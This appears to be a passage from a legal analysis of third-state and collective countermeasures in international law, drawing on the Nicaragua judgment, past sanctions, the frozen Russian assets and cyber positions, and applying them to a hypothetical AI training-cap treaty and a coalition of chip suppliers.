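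The critics' best authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had accused Nicaragua of supporting rebels in El Salvador and of raiding Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court held that even if this were true, only those three countries could have responded with proportionate countermeasures. As a third state, the United States could not take countermeasures, and particularly could not use force.

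Supporters of third-state countermeasures reply that the case was about force. Charney (1989), in *Third State Remedies in International Law*, reads the judgment as accepting that third states may have a right to take countermeasures in some circumstances. But the Court's use of the word "particularly" suggests that it did not mean only force. A better reply is that the Court treated the alleged acts as wrongs against three neighbours and did not discuss obligations owed to everyone. But the prohibition of aggression is itself owed to everyone, which weakens this reply. The judgment is good authority against a general right for third states to take countermeasures, but it does not settle whether there is an exception for collective obligations.

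### What states did before 2001, and how they justified it

Whether past sanctions created a customary right depends partly on how governments justified them. The Commission's commentary on Article 54 describes these cases:

| Year and target | Measure | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, Uganda | The United States banned trade | It should dissociate itself from a government committing genocide |
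| 1981, Poland and the Soviet Union | Western states suspended airlines' landing rights at once | The Commission records none |
| 1982, Argentina | European Community members and others imposed trade sanctions | The security exception in trade law, which other states disputed |
| 1986, South Africa | The United States suspended landing rights at once | To encourage a non-racial democracy |
| 1990, Iraq | European Community members and the United States froze assets and stopped trade | A response to the invasion, with Kuwait's consent |
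| 1998, Yugoslavia | European states froze funds and banned flights | Britain relied on "moral and political grounds" |

The Commission does not record an express claim to a right to take countermeasures in any of these cases. The measures against Argentina illustrate the difficulty. Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined the Europeans after a British request. The security exception may have made the general import ban lawful anyway, but the European embargo also suspended Argentina's rights under two agreements, on textiles and on mutton and lamb, which that exception did not cover.

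Other governments have instead argued that a fundamental change of circumstances justified suspending a treaty. When the Netherlands suspended a development treaty with Suriname in 1982, it said that the military government's human rights violations amounted to such a change. European Community members made the same argument in 1991 to suspend a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia without the six months' notice it required.

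Dawidowicz thinks the Commission underestimated how much state practice there was and how many regions it came from. Dawidowicz also thinks that when a measure breaks an obligation and no other excuse fits, the concept of third-party countermeasures is needed to explain it.

That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a government may act unlawfully or without asking its lawyers. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that past interventions in support of foreign opposition movements had not created a new right to intervene, partly because the intervening states had explained their policies without claiming a legal right. The same reasoning weakens most of the cases in the table.

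### Syria and the Russian central bank's assets

In 2011 a large and varied group of states froze assets belonging to Syria's president, its central bank or both. Switzerland froze $53 million in Syrian funds, according to a news report that Dawidowicz cites. In September 2012 sixty members of a working group on sanctions called on all states to freeze the central bank's assets at a minimum. They described their sanctions as "effective, proportional and coordinated". "Proportional" is a term from the law of countermeasures, but in their statement the members did not claim a right to take countermeasures.

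The measures against Russia are far larger. The EU and the G7 countries have frozen about €300 billion of Russian assets since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. It held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). That figure includes both private and central bank assets.

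Governments have justified the freeze in different ways. In April 2024 the US Congress declared in the REPO for Ukrainians Act that Russia's aggression legally entitled the United States to take proportionate countermeasures. The older cases lack such an express claim, but this one came from a legislature, and the United States holds only a small share of the frozen assets. In June 2024 the G7 leaders said that Russia's assets would remain immobilised until Russia ended its aggression and paid for the damage. Those are the aims of a countermeasure, but the leaders did not use the word and said only that they were acting consistently with applicable law. The EU calls its sanctions "restrictive measures", which could mean either retorsion or countermeasures.

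Some lawyers think the freeze on Russian state assets needs no legal excuse, because a state's immunity protects its property from foreign courts, not from sanctions imposed by foreign governments. If they are right, the freeze is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and is not evidence that third parties may take countermeasures. Even if they are wrong, the case is quite different from a breach of a training cap that binds only its parties, because Ukraine is an injured state that asked for the sanctions and Russia broke one of the most basic rules of international law.

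The EU has still not agreed to use the frozen Russian assets themselves. It tried and failed in 2025, and was discussing the idea again by August 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets*). On 18 November the European Commission instead proposed a €45 billion loan to Ukraine, backed by joint EU debt. The EU's ambassador in Kyiv, Katarína Mathernová, said that adding the assets to talks on the next long-term budget would make those talks impossible (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). EU leaders then met for 14 hours without agreeing on the loan, and the use of the assets remained in dispute (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).

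### National positions on collective cyber countermeasures

States have been more explicit about hacking. As Schack recounts, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said in May 2019 that states not directly injured by a malicious cyber operation may apply countermeasures to support the victim. But in September 2019 the French defence ministry said that international law does not authorise collective countermeasures.

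Other governments have since taken a range of positions. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to the idea that victim states could, in limited circumstances, ask other states to help them apply countermeasures. In 2022 Canada found too little state practice and *opinio juris* to support collective countermeasures, while Poland said that states may take countermeasures in the general interest, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms. Costa Rica went further in 2023 and accepted countermeasures by states that are not injured, either at the victim's request or in response to a breach of an obligation *erga omnes*.

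These statements are useful because the governments that favour collective countermeasures claim a legal right to take them, which they seldom did when imposing sanctions. But the statements are general and do not defend particular operations. Estonia, for example, has not announced that it broke an obligation to another country by hacking it on a victim's behalf. The statements also concern cyber operations, so they are only indirect evidence about whether states may withhold chips as a countermeasure.

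### State C and a coalition of chip suppliers

If France is right and its view applies beyond hacking, State C may not withhold chips it has promised to State A, even in version 1, where the ministry ordered the run. If State C withheld them, State A could take countermeasures.

The permissive view would give State C only limited help. State A owes the cap to the other parties and not to the whole world, so under the 2000 draft State C could take countermeasures only at State B's request. If State B made no request, because it had settled with State A for $500 million or did not want to provoke it, State C could take none. To act without a request, State C would need a broader rule that covers obligations owed to all the parties to a treaty. Crawford also suggested limiting countermeasures without a request to cases of "gross and well-attested breach". A ministry's order to exceed the cap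 fourfold might meet that test if the order had leaked. Version 2, where a regulator ignored warnings, probably would not.

Suppose that State C and four other countries make nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. If they have made no trade commitments to State A, they can all stop selling to it, whichever view is correct. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that a trade embargo and other economic pressure by the United States did not violate the customary rule against intervention, although the embargo did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. Where a trade agreement has a security exception, the five countries would probably rely on it before claiming a disputed right to take countermeasures.

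If each of the five countries has promised to sell State A 20,000 chips a month, and no exception applies, the coalition can lawfully withhold them only if the permissive view is right. Even then, five measures that are each proportionate could be excessive together. If State C alone withheld its chips for a year and State A could not replace them, State A would lose computing worth about $2.3 billion, at $2 per chip per hour, which is close to State B's loss. If all five countries did the same, State A would lose about $11.4 billion. A court should look at the total, and the 2000 draft would have required states acting together to cooperate in staying within the limits on countermeasures.

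Such a coalition could be very effective, but its power is also the reason to distrust it. Its members would probably have AI developers of their own, who would gain from a shortage of chips in State A. If one of the five exceeded the cap, the others might not act, and countries outside the coalition would have no chips to withhold. The permissive view would then mostly allow the coalition to act against other states, with little chance of the reverse. Requiring an independent finding of breach before the coalition acted would reduce the risk of self-interested countermeasures, but members would still be tempted to ignore a breach by an ally.

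### Helping State B with its own countermeasures

State C can often help State B without taking a countermeasure. It could share satellite images of D's data centre, lend State B money, or send engineers to explain how the chips work. If this help breaks no obligation to State A, State C does not need to justify it as a countermeasure.

State C must still consider Article 16 of the ILC Articles, which makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit an act that would be wrongful if either state committed it. If State B's countermeasure is lawful, there is no wrongful act to assist. But if a forged document had misled State B into taking an unlawful countermeasure, State C could share responsibility if it knew about the forgery.

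State B's right to take countermeasures excuses only State B's conduct. If State C, at State B's request, stops delivering chips it promised to State A, it breaks its own promise and needs its own right to take countermeasures. It also needs that right if its intelligence service locks D's engineers out of their data centre. Canada takes a similar position, accepting that a state may help a victim on request, for instance with technical expertise, but that the victim must decide how to respond.

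The one way around this is for State C to place a cyber unit at State B's disposal, so that State B can use it for a lawful countermeasure. Under Article 6, when a state lends one of its organs to another state, the organ's conduct counts as the borrower's if the organ exercises the borrower's governmental authority. But the unit would have to act under State B's exclusive direction and control. It would not qualify if it still took orders from State C, and State A would have good reason to question whether it did.

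### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a government's statement that it was not itself injured, that its measure breached an obligation, and that the law of countermeasures excused the breach. If states from several regions said this about real measures, and few states other than the targets objected, a customary right would be much easier to establish. More asset freezes with vague explanations would add little. Repeated objections from uninvolved governments, especially to measures against states they disliked, would be good evidence against the right.

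A court could also decide this question. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) that Russia's central bank challenged an EU regulation in September 2026 that stops it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear. If judges found that the freeze broke an obligation to Russia, they might have to say whether countermeasures excused it, but they could well decide the case on EU law alone. An ICJ ruling would carry more weight, if a suitable case ever reached the court. The Commission's new project on obligations *erga omnes* gives governments another chance to state their views on the law.

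Parties to an AI treaty need not wait for customary law to settle this question. If the treaty lets them cut off a violator's chip supply, it could expressly cover deliveries promised in other agreements between them. State C could then stop those deliveries without proving a customary right to do so.
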